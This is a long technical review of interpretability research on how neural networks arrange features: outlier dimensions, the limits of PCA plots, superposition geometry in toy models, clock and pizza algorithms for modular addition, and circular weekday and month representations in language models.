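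Some outliers are also useful for prediction. In *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025) studied entries in the last layer that have extreme values for at least half of all inputs. Each of the eight models they tested had between 4 and 38 such entries out of several thousand. Setting them to zero reduced accuracy at predicting the next token from 49.9% to 32.2% in Qwen-14B and from 43.0% to 34.3% in Pythia-12B, but by less than half a percentage point in OPT-13B and Gemma-9B. Removing the same number of random entries made almost no difference.

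When Macocco and colleagues kept only the outliers, accuracy was at most 7.4%, and most of the models mainly predicted common tokens such as "the". Large values can therefore be important without containing most of the information a model needs for its predictions. The outliers may not even dominate the first principal components, because PCA's centring step removes the part of a value that is the same for every input.

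### When a few components are enough

In support of the opposing view, a few components sometimes preserve nearly all of a network's performance. Four dimensions were enough for the bracket model on familiar patterns, and Kitouni and colleagues' networks kept most of their accuracy in predicting nuclear properties with only a few components. These results show that the plotted directions contain enough information for the test used. Whether they also show that the network doesn't use the other directions depends on what the test required.

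If the small feature in the worked example determines the right answer in only 1% of a test's cases, a simplified network that lacks the feature and guesses between two answers in those cases would still score 99.5%. To support the claim that the discarded features have no effect, the test must include enough cases in which one of them would change the answer. Researchers may not know what such cases look like, so they can try longer, rarer and more complex inputs than those used for the PCA. They can also compare all the output probabilities of the original and simplified networks, because a discarded feature may shift them without changing the most likely answer.

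Researchers can also remove the leading components and keep the rest. Lampinen and colleagues tested one of their networks both ways. With only the first two components, it was perfect on the easy feature but at chance on the hard one, which needed at least four components. When they instead removed components from the top, performance dropped first on the easy feature and later on the hard one, which relied on the lower-ranked components.

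Steering along the plotted directions can't rule out that the plot omits features the model uses. Lampinen and colleagues point out in *Representation biases* that researchers usually choose what to intervene on with PCA or similar methods, so they won't test a feature those methods missed. Pushing strongly on one feature can also override another that would normally affect the same output, which makes the first look like the only cause. Giving every component equal weight doesn't solve the problem, because many low-variance components are noise.

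Occasionally, a network's weights are enough to show that most directions in a layer have no effect on the output. The last hidden layer of Lampinen and colleagues' simplest network had 64 units and fed only two outputs, each based on a weighted sum of the 64 values. Moving the activations in any direction perpendicular to both sets of weights changes neither output, so 62 of the 64 dimensions have no effect. This rarely works for language models, because their last layer feeds tens of thousands of outputs, which together can depend on every dimension.

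In the small network, a two-dimensional plot could show everything the outputs depend on. The first two principal components spanned a different plane, and both separated the inputs by the easy feature. A plot along the two sets of output weights would have shown four groups, one for each combination of the easy and hard features.

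## Superposition in two dimensions and in thousands

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) used networks with only two internal dimensions to show that training can produce superposition, and found that five features formed a regular pentagon. Superposition carries over to larger networks much better than the pentagon does. In thousands of dimensions, each feature can overlap very slightly with nearly all the others instead of strongly with a few, and a flat picture can't show this arrangement.

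### Five features in two dimensions

The network compresses the values of n features into m numbers and then tries to restore them. Its input x lists one value per feature. A matrix W with one column per feature turns x into h = Wx, so column wᵢ is the direction of feature i. The output is

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b),

where b contains one constant per feature, called its bias, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Training minimises

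L = Σₓ Σᵢ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²,

where the importance Iᵢ sets how much errors in feature i count. Each feature is zero with probability S, its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1.

Without the ReLU, the network cannot do better than PCA, so it keeps the m most important features and drops the rest. With the ReLU, the result depends on sparsity. Elhage and colleagues trained networks to store five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When every feature was always active, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity, it stored four features in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five as a pentagon.

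Neighbouring directions in a regular pentagon are 72° apart, and the remaining pairs are 144° apart. If each direction has length one, the dot products are cos 72° = 0.31 and cos 144° = −0.81. When one feature is active with a value of 1, the five readings before the ReLU are 1, 0.31, 0.31, −0.81 and −0.81. The ReLU sets the two negative readings to zero, the correct value for an absent feature, so the strongest interference causes no error.

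The table compares the three arrangements when all features are equally important, all directions have length one and there are no biases. It adds up the squared errors over the five cases in which exactly one feature is active with a value of 1.

| Arrangement | Features stored | Error without ReLU | Error with ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two perpendicular directions | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Two opposite pairs | 4 | 5 | 1 |
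| Pentagon | 5 | 7.5 | 0.95 |

Without the ReLU or biases, no arrangement in two dimensions has an error below 3, so storing more than two features doesn't help. With the ReLU, the pentagon does best by a small margin. A negative bias can improve it by cancelling the readings of 0.31. The bias also lowers the reading of the active feature, but the network can offset this by making its vectors longer. Elhage and colleagues found that when each feature was active 5% of the time, the network kept the pentagon through moderate changes to how often one of them was active. It switched to two opposite pairs when that feature became about 2.5 times rarer than the others.

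The calculation also shows why the features have to be sparse. Suppose two non-neighbouring features are both active with a value of 1. The readout for each is 1 − 0.81 = 0.19, while the readout for the absent feature between them is 0.31 + 0.31 = 0.62, so the network would wrongly represent the absent feature more strongly than the two present ones. At 90% sparsity, about 20% of the inputs with any active feature have at least two, compared with only about 2% at 99% sparsity.

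These networks were small enough to plot but hard to train. Elhage and colleagues report that optimisation was much harder in two dimensions than in three, and that they got clean results by training each network several times and keeping the one with the lowest loss. Their plots therefore show the best solutions instead of typical ones, even though they did not select for a pleasing shape.

### Recurring shapes in thirty dimensions

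The shapes also appeared in a network too large to plot. Elhage and colleagues trained networks with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions at many levels of sparsity. They measured how much of a dimension each feature had to itself with the formula

Dᵢ = ‖wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (ŵᵢ · wⱼ)²,

where ŵᵢ is wᵢ scaled to length one and the sum includes feature i itself. A feature with no overlaps has a dimensionality of 1. In a pentagon, the squared overlaps with the other four features add up to 1.5, so each feature has 1/(1 + 1.5) = 2/5 of a dimension.

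The dimensionalities of many features clustered at a few fractions, each of which matches a particular shape. If features could share dimensions in any proportion, their dimensionalities should vary smoothly with sparsity.

| Shape | Features | Dimensions | Dimensionality of each feature | Features per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 3/4 | 1.3 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 2/3 | 1.5 |
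| Opposite pair | 2 | 1 | 1/2 | 2 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 2/5 | 2.5 |
| Square antiprism (two parallel squares, one twisted by 45°) | 8 | 3 | 3/8 | 2.7 |

The researchers also drew graphs that linked any two features whose directions were not perpendicular. The graphs split into separate pieces, each a small shape in its own subspace, perpendicular to the rest, so features in different pieces don't interfere. Pairs of features pointing in opposite directions were especially common and appeared over a wide range of sparsities. One reason may be that m dimensions can hold at most 2m directions with no positive dot products between them, and opposite pairs reach that limit.

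The researchers identified the shapes in the toy model from fractions and graphs instead of a projection, which is good evidence that the shapes are real. PCA would probably have missed them. Suppose 75 independent, equally active features form 15 pentagons in perpendicular planes of a 30-dimensional space. The activation vectors then vary equally in every direction, so any two principal components explain just 6.7% of the variance, and a plot of them would look like a blob even though every feature belongs to a pentagon.

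Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Superposition*, explain mathematically why such pieces can form. They trained 3,200 toy networks with 1,024 features and 16 to 512 dimensions, and found that the dimensionalities of the features added up to almost exactly m. They proved that if the total is exactly m, the features split into groups in perpendicular subspaces, and each group is a tight frame. A tight frame is a set of vectors for which

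Σ wᵢwᵢᵀ = λI

within its subspace, meaning that the vectors cover every direction there equally. All the shapes in the table are tight frames.

The theorem doesn't require the groups to be small, though. A single group of 1,024 directions spread evenly through all 512 dimensions would also satisfy it, and no part of that arrangement would form a polygon. Random directions can also produce a total near m. By a rough calculation, 1,024 random directions of equal length would reach about 99% of the maximum in 16 dimensions but only about 67% in 512, so the result is much more informative for the wider networks. Ivanov and colleagues found that the groups were less distinct when features were very sparse, and they checked the total only in toy models.

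### The smallest possible overlap

More dimensions allow much smaller overlaps. For n directions of length one in m dimensions, the Welch bound gives a minimum for the largest overlap, ignoring its sign:

max |wᵢ · wⱼ| ≥ √[(n − m) / (m(n − 1))].

The bound follows from the n-by-n matrix of all the overlaps, which has 1s on the diagonal. Its eigenvalues add up to n, and at most m of them are non-zero, so their squares add up to at least n²/m. The sum of the squared eigenvalues also equals the sum of the squared entries. Subtracting the n diagonal entries and dividing by the number of remaining entries, n(n − 1), shows that the mean squared overlap is at least (n − m)/(m(n − 1)). The largest overlap can't be smaller than the square root of this mean.

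The table gives the bound for the pentagon, for a GPT-2 small SAE dictionary of the size mentioned earlier, and for 100,000 directions in 4,096 dimensions.

| | 5 in 2 | 24,576 in 768 | 100,000 in 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directions per dimension | 2.5 | 32 | 24 |
| Lower bound on the largest overlap | 0.61 | 0.036 | 0.015 |
| Angle at that overlap | 52° | 88° | 89.1° |

The largest overlap in the pentagon is 0.81, well above its bound of 0.61. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) explains that directions reach the bound only if they form an equiangular tight frame, whose overlaps are all the same size. With real numbers, such a frame can have at most m(m + 1)/2 directions in m dimensions. In two dimensions, the maximum is three, which form a triangle. The pentagon does have the smallest possible mean squared overlap, and the ReLU removes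 its largest overlaps because they are negative.

If small overlaps are acceptable, the number of directions that fit also grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, as Elhage and colleagues note. For two random directions in m dimensions, the chance that their overlap exceeds ε in size is at most 2exp(−mε²/2). So at least about exp(mε²/4) directions can fit with every overlap below ε. For ε = 0.2, this guarantees more than 2,000 directions in 768 dimensions and about 600 quadrillion in 4,096, while only two fit in two dimensions. Doubling m squares the guaranteed number, but a plot of a two-dimensional network doesn't show this growth.

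### A few strong interferers or many weak ones

A network can't use all those directions at the same time. If 50 of 100,000 features are active with a value of 1 in 4,096 dimensions, an absent feature receives 50 small contributions, some positive and some negative. Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent Phases of Superposition*, approximate their sum as random noise. When the overlaps are as small as the Welch bound allows, its standard deviation is

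√50 × 0.0153 ≈ 0.11.

With a bias of −0.5, an absent feature gives a false reading only if its noise exceeds 0.5, or 4.6 standard deviations. The 99,950 absent features together give an average of about 0.2 false readings per input. With 200 active features, the noise doubles and about 1,000 absent features give false readings.

In the pentagon, the error depends on which features are active, because some pairs overlap strongly and others interfere only negatively. The error in the large network depends mainly on how many features are active. The ReLU also plays a different role in the large network. Ivanitskiy and colleagues proved that in equiangular tight frames with more than m + 1 directions, positive and negative overlaps are fairly balanced for every feature, with at most one exception. The network therefore can't make most of the interference negative for the ReLU to remove, so the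 interference has to be weak enough for a bias to remove.

Weak interference is easier to remove than strong interference. If the network arranged the 100,000 features as polygons in 2,048 perpendicular planes, each plane would hold about 49 features, with neighbours 7° apart. The mean squared overlap would be the same as if the directions were evenly spread. But a single active feature would have overlaps above 0.5 with 16 others, and a bias of −0.5 would not remove any of the 16 false readings. With evenly spread directions, the same bias would remove every false reading.

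Weak overlaps can still add up. If about 33 active features each had a positive overlap of 0.0153 with an absent feature, they would give it a reading of 0.5. This is why Ivanitskiy and colleagues obtained different limits for random and worst-case sets of active features. For features that are either on or off, they proved that one ReLU layer can identify the active ones when up to roughly m/log n features, chosen at random, are active. For equiangular tight frames, it can identify every set of up to roughly √m active features. In the example, these limits are about 360 and 64, ignoring constant factors.

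A network with too many active features for its width may leave some out. Guo and colleagues trained toy networks with 10,000 equally common features, about 50 of them active at a time, and varied the number of dimensions. In narrow networks, the features split into two groups, one with vectors of ordinary length and one with vectors of almost zero length. The number of stored features always exceeded the number of dimensions, and grew with width until the network stored them all. The width at which this happened was proportional to

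Ē log(n/Ē),

where Ē is the average number of active features. Beyond that width, the error fell roughly in proportion to 1/m.

Guo and colleagues predicted the number of stored features and the error quite accurately by treating the interference as random noise, without needing to know whether any features formed polygons. Small shapes therefore aren't necessary to explain how well large toy models perform, though these networks may still contain them.

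### Overlaps measured in language models

Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, measured overlaps in four families of language models (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia), with models of up to about 70 billion parameters. They used the output matrix, which has one vector for each token the model can predict, and treated each token as a feature. The mean squared overlap was roughly 1/m, though the data were too noisy for them to fit a line.

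The large-network account predicts this, but random directions would give the same result. GPT-2 small has 50,257 tokens and 768 dimensions, so the Welch bound is 0.0358, and random directions have a typical overlap of 1/√768, or 0.0361. Researchers would also need the full distribution of overlaps, not just the mean, to distinguish weak overlaps with many tokens from strong overlaps with a few, because any tight frame of equal-length vectors has the same mean, including one made of polygons in perpendicular planes.

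The lengths of the token vectors are more informative. More than 50,000 non-zero vectors have to overlap in 768 dimensions, but in toy models training often shrinks the vectors of less important features almost to zero. Liu and colleagues found no group of tokens with such short vectors in the language models. This supports the prediction that models store more features than they have dimensions, at least for tokens. It is weaker evidence about features such as "this text is in French", which don't have their own row in any matrix.

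Liu and colleagues compared how prediction error changes with width, m. In their toy model, the error was proportional to 1/m for a wide range of feature frequencies. In the language models, they fitted an error proportional to 1/m^0.91, plus a constant for each combination of model family and dataset. The two exponents are close, but wider language models usually have more layers, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that what those layers do also affects the error. The match is therefore only suggestive evidence that interference limits real models.

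In *A Gauge Theory of Superposition*, Javidnia (2026) instead learned separate dictionaries of directions for different groups of activation vectors in Llama 3.2 3B. Javidnia used a version of the Welch bound to show that some interference was unavoidable among directions whose interactions matter for the model's predictions. Like the measurements of token vectors, this result supports superposition but does not identify a particular shape.

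### Features that occur together

The polygons also depend on the features being independent, and features in language are not. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks on features that always appeared together and found that the networks placed them at right angles if there was room and side by side if there wasn't. Six independent features do not form a hexagon in this model, but in one experiment three pairs of features that appeared together formed one in two dimensions, with the members of each pair next to each other.

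As Elhage and colleagues made the six features more common, the pairs merged one after another. For each merged pair, the network stored only the sum of the two features, which is their first principal component, and lost the difference. When the features were active at least half the time, the solution was equivalent to PCA. Features that never appeared together tended to point in opposite directions.

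Correlations also affect which features end up next to each other. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) compares ten networks trained under each of several conditions by calculating the overlap between every pair of features in each network, then correlating these overlaps between networks.

| Features and dimensions | Uncorrelated | Correlated in pairs | Globally correlated |
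|---|---|---|---|
| 6 in 2 | 0.18 | 0.47 | 0.92 |
| 30 in 10 | 0.17 | 0.26 | 0.88 |
| 90 in 30 | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.80 |

When features are uncorrelated, knowing which ones overlap in one network is little help in predicting which will overlap in the next. The same polygon could appear in every network's plot even though which features were neighbours on it was mostly accidental. When features had global correlations, the overlaps were similar across networks, so they must reflect the data. This supports Mendel's claim that the placement of features matters, but only where the features are related.

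The circle of months that Prieto and colleagues found in a network trained on Wikipedia word lists is an example of such placement. They explain it partly by the length of the vectors. Storing five independent features as a pentagon of unit vectors requires a total squared length of 5, while a PCA-like solution in two dimensions requires 2. Weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights, therefore favours the PCA-like solution, which can also be accurate if a few components capture most of the correlations.

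Their experiments fit this explanation. With 200 dimensions, the word vectors formed clusters of related words, such as sports terms or names. The clusters became weaker with 800 dimensions but reappeared when the team added weight decay. For independent features, however, Liu and colleagues found that weight decay made their toy networks store fewer features, because these had no shared structure that the networks could use to shorten their vectors.

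### Polygons in language models

Elhage and colleagues expected superposition to carry over to real networks but were much less sure that its geometry would. They described the shapes as almost "too elegant to be true" and thought there was a good chance they were at least partly specific to the toy model. Later work supports this distinction between superposition and its geometry.

Capacity is one reason to doubt that polygons are common in language models. The shapes that Elhage and colleagues identified hold at most 2.7 features per dimension, or about 11,000 features in 4,096 dimensions. If a model that wide stores 100,000 features, at least 89% of them must be arranged in some other way. But nobody knows how many features a language model stores, and we can't infer the number from the size of an SAE dictionary because researchers choose that size.

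Features in language also vary greatly in frequency. In Liu and colleagues' toy model, common features overlapped little with one another, while rare ones overlapped more. Elhage and colleagues found that a moderate difference in frequency stretches a pentagon, but a large one breaks it. Regular polygons are therefore most likely among features that are about equally common and don't tend to occur together.

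Prieto and colleagues note that researchers have found circles and clusters in language models, not the regular shapes of the toy model. This is weaker evidence against those shapes than it seems, because the best-documented search was unlikely to find them. In Mistral 7B, Engels and colleagues linked SAE directions only if their cosine similarity was at least 0.5. Neighbouring features in a pentagon have a similarity of 0.31, and the two features in an opposite pair have −1, so the method would have split both shapes into single directions before anyone looked at a plot.

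Strongly negative overlaps would be easy to count without a plot. Random directions in 4,096 dimensions have overlaps with a standard deviation of about 0.016, so a value of −0.5 would almost never occur by chance. But an opposite pair could also come from an SAE splitting a single property, such as temperature, into one direction for hot and another for cold. To match the toy model, the two features would have to be unrelated in meaning and rarely active together.

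## What plots showed and missed in networks trained on modular addition

Researchers can check plots of small networks trained on modular addition unusually thoroughly, because they can run every possible input and trace the calculation through the weights. These networks depend on the circles that PCA shows. But a two-dimensional plot shows only one of several circles, and it doesn't show how a network combines two numbers after placing them on the circles. Researchers needed other measurements to study the full set of circles and how the network combines the numbers, and they still disagree about how it combines them.

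### Adding numbers by adding angles

In modular addition, sums wrap around at a fixed number p, the modulus, so 8 + 6 = 2 when p = 12. The network receives two numbers a and b from 0 to p − 1 and assigns a score, or logit, to each possible answer c. It first looks up a learned vector, called an embedding, for each number.

In *Towards Understanding Grokking* (2022), Liu, Kitouni and colleagues plotted the first two principal components of these embeddings at different stages of training. Grokking is when a network starts to answer new questions correctly long after it has memorised the training examples. The plots became orderly at about the time this happened.

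A year later, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what such a network calculates. They trained a one-layer transformer with p = 113, 128-dimensional embeddings and a layer of 512 neurons on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. They then applied a Fourier transform, which measures how much of each frequency a sequence contains, rather than looking for shapes in a plot. At frequency k, the number a corresponds to the angle wa, where w = 2πk/p. Only six of the 56 possible frequencies were strong in the embeddings, and the rest of the network used five of them: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

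For each of these frequencies, the embeddings supply the sines and cosines of wa and wb. The network combines them according to the school formulas

cos(w(a + b)) = cos wa cos wb − sin wa sin wb,

sin(w(a + b)) = sin wa cos wb + cos wa sin wb,

and gives each answer c the score

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos wc + sin(w(a + b)) sin wc.

The score for each frequency is highest when c is the correct answer. A weighted sum of the scores for the five frequencies explained 95% of the variance of the logits.

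Nanda and colleagues tested this account by removing parts of the network's activations. If the account is right, ten directions in the space of neuron activations, a sine and a cosine for each frequency, should carry all the information used to compute the logits. Keeping only those ten directions cut the network's loss by half. Removing them and keeping everything else raised the loss to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 that comes from giving all 113 answers equal probability. Friedman and colleagues' simplified bracket models had failed on inputs harder than those in training. That cannot happen here, because the training and test pairs together cover every possible input.

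### Two dimensions for each frequency

One circle doesn't separate 113 possible answers well. At a single frequency, the correct answer scores 1 and its two neighbours on the circle score 0.998. Several frequencies solve this because each puts the numbers in a different order around its circle. The neighbours of 0 are 8 and 105 at frequency 14, but 42 and 71 at frequency 35. If the network's five frequencies had equal weight, the correct answer would score 5 and the best wrong answer about 2.6.

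Each number is therefore a point with ten main coordinates. If the five circles were the same size, a plot of one of them would show a fifth of the variance. Plotting the coordinates two at a time gives 45 possible plots, and only the five that pair the sine and cosine of the same frequency show a circle. The others show Lissajous curves, like those PCA produces from random walks.

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, published such plots for pairs of components in a network with p = 91. A Fourier transform of each component gave its frequency, which was 35 for components 1 and 2, 8 for components 3 and 4, and 25 for components 5 and 6. Each of these pairs formed a circle, but the six plots that mixed frequencies, such as components 1 and 3, did not.

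Even the first circle did not separate all 91 numbers. Its frequency, 35, and the modulus, 91, are both divisible by 7, so the numbers shared 13 positions, with seven at each. The network needs its other frequencies to distinguish numbers at the same position.

The number of circles depends on the architecture as well as the task. In networks with learned embeddings, McCracken and colleagues found that the number of frequencies grew roughly as the logarithm of the modulus p, for p up to several thousand. But the simpler network in Gromov's *Grokking modular arithmetic* (2023), which has no learned embeddings, uses every frequency. With p = 113, that would be 56 frequencies and 112 dimensions.

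The two-dimensional picture has nevertheless persisted. In *Beyond Neural Collapse*, Tan, Gai and Zhang (2026) say that networks consistently learn a single flat circle on this task. They cite Nanda and colleagues in support, although the network Nanda and colleagues studied used five circles. They also prove that, with enough weight decay, one circle beats an arrangement that separates all the answers equally, which takes 96 dimensions for their p of 97. The proof compares only these two arrangements, not solutions with several circles.

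Tan and colleagues report that their network's output weights have an effective rank of 2, so the network may use only one frequency. McCracken and colleagues say that such solutions are possible but rare. The circles in Tan and colleagues' PCA plots don't show whether the network uses one frequency, because a network with five circles could produce the same plots.

### Two ways to use the same circle

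Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained two kinds of one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 59. One had standard attention, and the other had constant attention, which always gives both numbers the same weight. Both usually placed the numbers on circles, so plots of the embeddings couldn't distinguish the two kinds of transformer.

The team called the algorithm that Nanda and colleagues had described the clock. It has to multiply sines and cosines, which standard attention can do. Constant attention only adds vectors, and adding two points on a circle gives

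(cos wa + cos wb, sin wa + sin wb) = 2 cos(w(a − b)/2) · (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2)).

All pairs with the same sum lie on one line through the centre, so the lines for the different answers divide the disc into slices like a pizza. The line's angle is half the one the network needs. The neurons can double it with absolute values, because |cos t| − |sin t| is approximately cos 2t, and two ReLUs are enough to make an absolute value. The score for answer c is then

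|cos(w(a − b)/2)| cos(w(a + b − c)).

This score differs from the clock's only in the first factor, which depends on how far apart a and b are on the circle. If they are almost opposite, their sum lies near the centre and the signal is weak. With p = 59, the factor can be as low as 0.027.

Zhong and colleagues saw this dependence when they plotted the correct answer's logit as colour on a grid, with one row for each value of a − b. In their example with constant attention, each row was nearly uniform in colour, while their example with standard attention showed no such pattern. They then measured the dependence.

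| | Standard attention | Constant attention |
|---|---|---|
| Distance irrelevance | 0.85 | 0.17 |
| Gradient symmetricity | 33% | 99% |

Distance irrelevance is the average spread of the correct logits among pairs with the same a − b, divided by their spread over all pairs. A low value means the correct logit depends mostly on the distance between the two numbers, as in the pizza algorithm. Gradient symmetricity is the cosine similarity between a logit's gradients with respect to the two embeddings. It is high for the pizza algorithm because adding the two embeddings treats them alike.

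The team also reduced the embeddings of the constant-attention network to one circle at a time. The pizza formula then explained about 99% of the variance in the logits, compared with about 75% for the clock formula. A formula can therefore explain about three quarters of the variance and still describe the wrong algorithm.

In the same network, PCA showed three extra circles, arranged so that they worked best for the pairs on which the main three were weakest. Removing them lowered accuracy only from 100% to 99.7%, though their arrangement had made them look like an important correction. The team suggests that these circles helped early in training and mattered much less later.

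### The networks without clean circles

Zhong and colleagues based their main comparison on networks with circular embeddings. To select them, they measured the share of variance that a single frequency explains in each of the first four principal components, and kept networks where the four shares averaged at least 99.5%. Only 34% of the successful one-layer transformers passed, and 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers.

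"The Clock and the Pizza" reports that its comparison of clocks and pizzas covered about a third of the one-layer networks and a small minority of the deeper ones. Some of the excluded networks had embeddings that looked like lines or three-dimensional Lissajous curves, which the paper left for future study. It also includes the results for all the networks, which were noisier.

McCracken and colleagues say their component-by-component plots resolve these open cases, because non-circular shapes appear when the plotted components have different frequencies. That explains how a network full of circles can produce a Lissajous curve, but not why networks failed the filter. The filter looks at one component at a time, so four pure waves with four different frequencies would score 100%.

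The excluded networks must have had principal components that mixed several frequencies or weren't waves. But PCA may mix two circles of equal variance, even in a network whose circles are ordinary. Some of the excluded networks may therefore use the same circles as the rest. A Fourier transform of the full embeddings, instead of each component, could show how many do.

### The same disc in both networks

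In *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations* (2025), Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues reanalysed one clock and one pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had published. They looked at the inputs to the first layer of neurons, a later stage than the embeddings, where attention has already combined the two numbers. For each frequency, they ran PCA on the inputs to all the neurons that responded mainly to it, using all 3,481 pairs of numbers.

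Both networks produced the filled disc that the pizza algorithm predicts. If attention in the clock network had already added the angles, pairs with the same sum would have landed on the same point, and the points would have formed a circle. Two components explained more than 99% of the variance.

The team explains the disc with a simple formula for a neuron's input:

N(a, b) = cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + ψ),

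where φ and ψ are the neuron's shifts for the two numbers. If φ = ψ in every neuron, the formula becomes

N(a, b) = (cos wa + cos wb) cos φ − (sin wa + sin wb) sin φ.

The two sums in brackets then determine the input to every neuron and are the coordinates of the disc. If the shifts differ, the neurons' inputs depend separately on cos wa, sin wa, cos wb and sin wb. The points then form a torus, the surface of a doughnut, in four dimensions. The team found a torus in a network that places the two embeddings side by side instead of adding them. The first four principal components each explained about 25% of the variance, so a two-dimensional plot would leave out about half of it.

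Two plots can't show what networks generally do, so the team trained 703 networks of each type and recorded which pair (a, b) activated each neuron most. When the shifts are equal, that pair lies on the diagonal, where a = b. The team compared the distributions of these pairs using maximum mean discrepancy, which is zero when two distributions are identical. The discrepancy was about 0.03 between the two attention types and at least 0.17 between either of them and the side-by-side network.

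They also identified shapes without plotting them, using persistent homology. This method links points within a gradually increasing distance of each other and records which holes last. It produces Betti numbers, which count connected pieces, loops and enclosed spaces.

| Shape | Connected pieces | Loops | Enclosed spaces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disc | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Circle | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Torus | 1 | 2 | 1 |

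The team applied this to 100 networks of each type at each depth from one to three layers. In the first layer, both attention types mostly produced discs, and the side-by-side networks produced tori. In later layers, the points formed discs or circles. This method doesn't depend on choosing a plane, but it still makes mistakes. It sometimes classified the logits as a disc, and in every such case that the team checked by hand, the method had missed a small hole.

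### What remains of the distinction

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the clock is possible in theory but does not occur naturally, but their evidence supports a weaker claim. The formula for N contains no products of sines and cosines, so it excludes the clock by assumption, and the conclusion depends on how well the formula fits real neurons. It fits most of them, but the team found that a few neurons in the standard-attention network also responded directly to a + b, as the clock requires. A small contribution from such responses could easily be present even when a disc accounts for more than 99% of the variance.

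The older measurements still separate the two types on average. The discrepancy between the types was 0.78 for gradient symmetricity and 0.21 for distance irrelevance, compared with 0.03 for the neurons' preferred pairs. Individual networks of the two types overlapped on both older measures, so neither can reliably classify a single network.

The results of Nanda and colleagues also support this. Along each of their ten directions, a multiple of cos(w(a + b)) or sin(w(a + b)) explained 93% to 98% of the variance. In a pure pizza network, the factor |cos(w(a − b)/2)| would limit this share to 8/π², or about 81%. Their network's output therefore depended less on the distance between a and b than the pizza formula predicts.

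The two types probably differ only in degree. Both start mainly from sums of waves, and standard attention adds an amount of multiplication that varies between networks. Zhong and colleagues had already suggested that hybrids exist. They also found a network with standard attention and a width of 1,024 that counted as a pizza on both measures.

### Timing, and the wrong set of waves

The early plots showed the circles correctly but were a poor guide to when the mechanism formed. Nanda and colleagues tracked how much their network relied on the five frequencies by removing them from the logits at each stage of training. Removing them began to do more damage after about 1,400 passes through the training data, but the loss on new pairs dropped suddenly only after about 9,400. The embeddings became much more concentrated on a few frequencies in that later period, when weight decay removed the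 rest of the memorised solution. A plot of the embeddings would therefore have become tidy thousands of passes after the network started to build the mechanism.

Fourier analysis can also mislead. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) found that networks trained on modular multiplication used all frequencies equally, which suggested a much more complicated solution than for addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) traced this result to the order of the numbers in the analysis.

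If p is prime, every number from 1 to p − 1 is a power of some fixed number modulo p, so multiplying two of them means adding their exponents. Modulo 7, for example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so their product is 3⁵, which equals 5. The embeddings contain only a few frequencies when the numbers are ordered by exponent instead of by size, and the network multiplies by adding angles.

PCA gives the same arrangement of points whatever order the researcher lists the numbers in, so it can show a circle that a Fourier transform in the usual order spreads over every frequency. *Learning to grok* (2024) reports circles of this kind in PCA plots for a related set of tasks. In its smaller models, the numbers formed two circles, one for even exponents and one for odd. The same kind of plot showed no such structure in a larger model, which may have worked differently or had its circles somewhere else.

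## Whether large language models use the same geometry

Large language models contain circles and helices like those in small networks, and moving a model's activations along these shapes can change its answers. But a large model can contain the same shape as a small network without having the small network's mechanism for using it.

Transfer from a toy model to a large one can meet three standards. The weakest requires only that the shape be present in the large model's activations. A stricter one requires that the large model use the shape, so that moving an activation vector to a new position on it changes the output to match. The strictest requires that the large model run the toy model's algorithm on the shape, which for modular addition means adding angles around the circle.

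### Moving a weekday around its circle

The circles of weekdays and months meet the second standard in two models. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024), a retitled version of the paper on those circles, tested models on problems such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is". The table shows how many each model solved.

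| | Weekdays (49 problems) | Months (144 problems) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |
| Expected from guessing | 7 | 12 |

GPT-2 has the circles but does no better than chance, so finding a circle in a model doesn't show that the model can calculate with it.

For the two larger models, the team tested whether changing the position on the circle changes the answer. They took the activation vectors x at the token for the starting day and reduced them to their first five principal components, Wx. They then fitted a "circular probe", a linear map P from five dimensions to two that places day α as close as possible to

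c(α) = (cos(2πα/7), sin(2πα/7)).

To make the model treat Monday as Thursday, they moved the vector to Thursday's position on the circle and set everything else in it to its average over all the problems, x̄. In symbols, the new vector is

x̄ + WᵀP⁺(c(α′) − PWx̄),

where α′ is the new day and P⁺ converts a position in the plane back into five components. The new position comes from the formula for a circle, not from a recorded activation vector.

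The team made 294 such changes for weekdays and 1,584 for months, and measured how much each change raised the new answer's logit relative to the old one's. As baselines, they copied the entire vector from a problem with the new day or month, copied only its first five components, or replaced the vector with the average. In early layers, changing the circle had almost as much effect as copying the entire vector, and usually more than copying the five components.

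The comparison with the five components isn't quite fair. That baseline left the rest of the vector unchanged, so information about the old day could still affect the answer. The circular intervention averaged that information out.

The probe's fit is also weak evidence of calendar order. The average vectors for the seven days span six dimensions after centring. If the five components varied only with the day, a linear map could therefore explain about five sixths of the variance in the days' positions on a circle, even if they were placed in random order. For twelve months, the share would be 5/11, or 45%.

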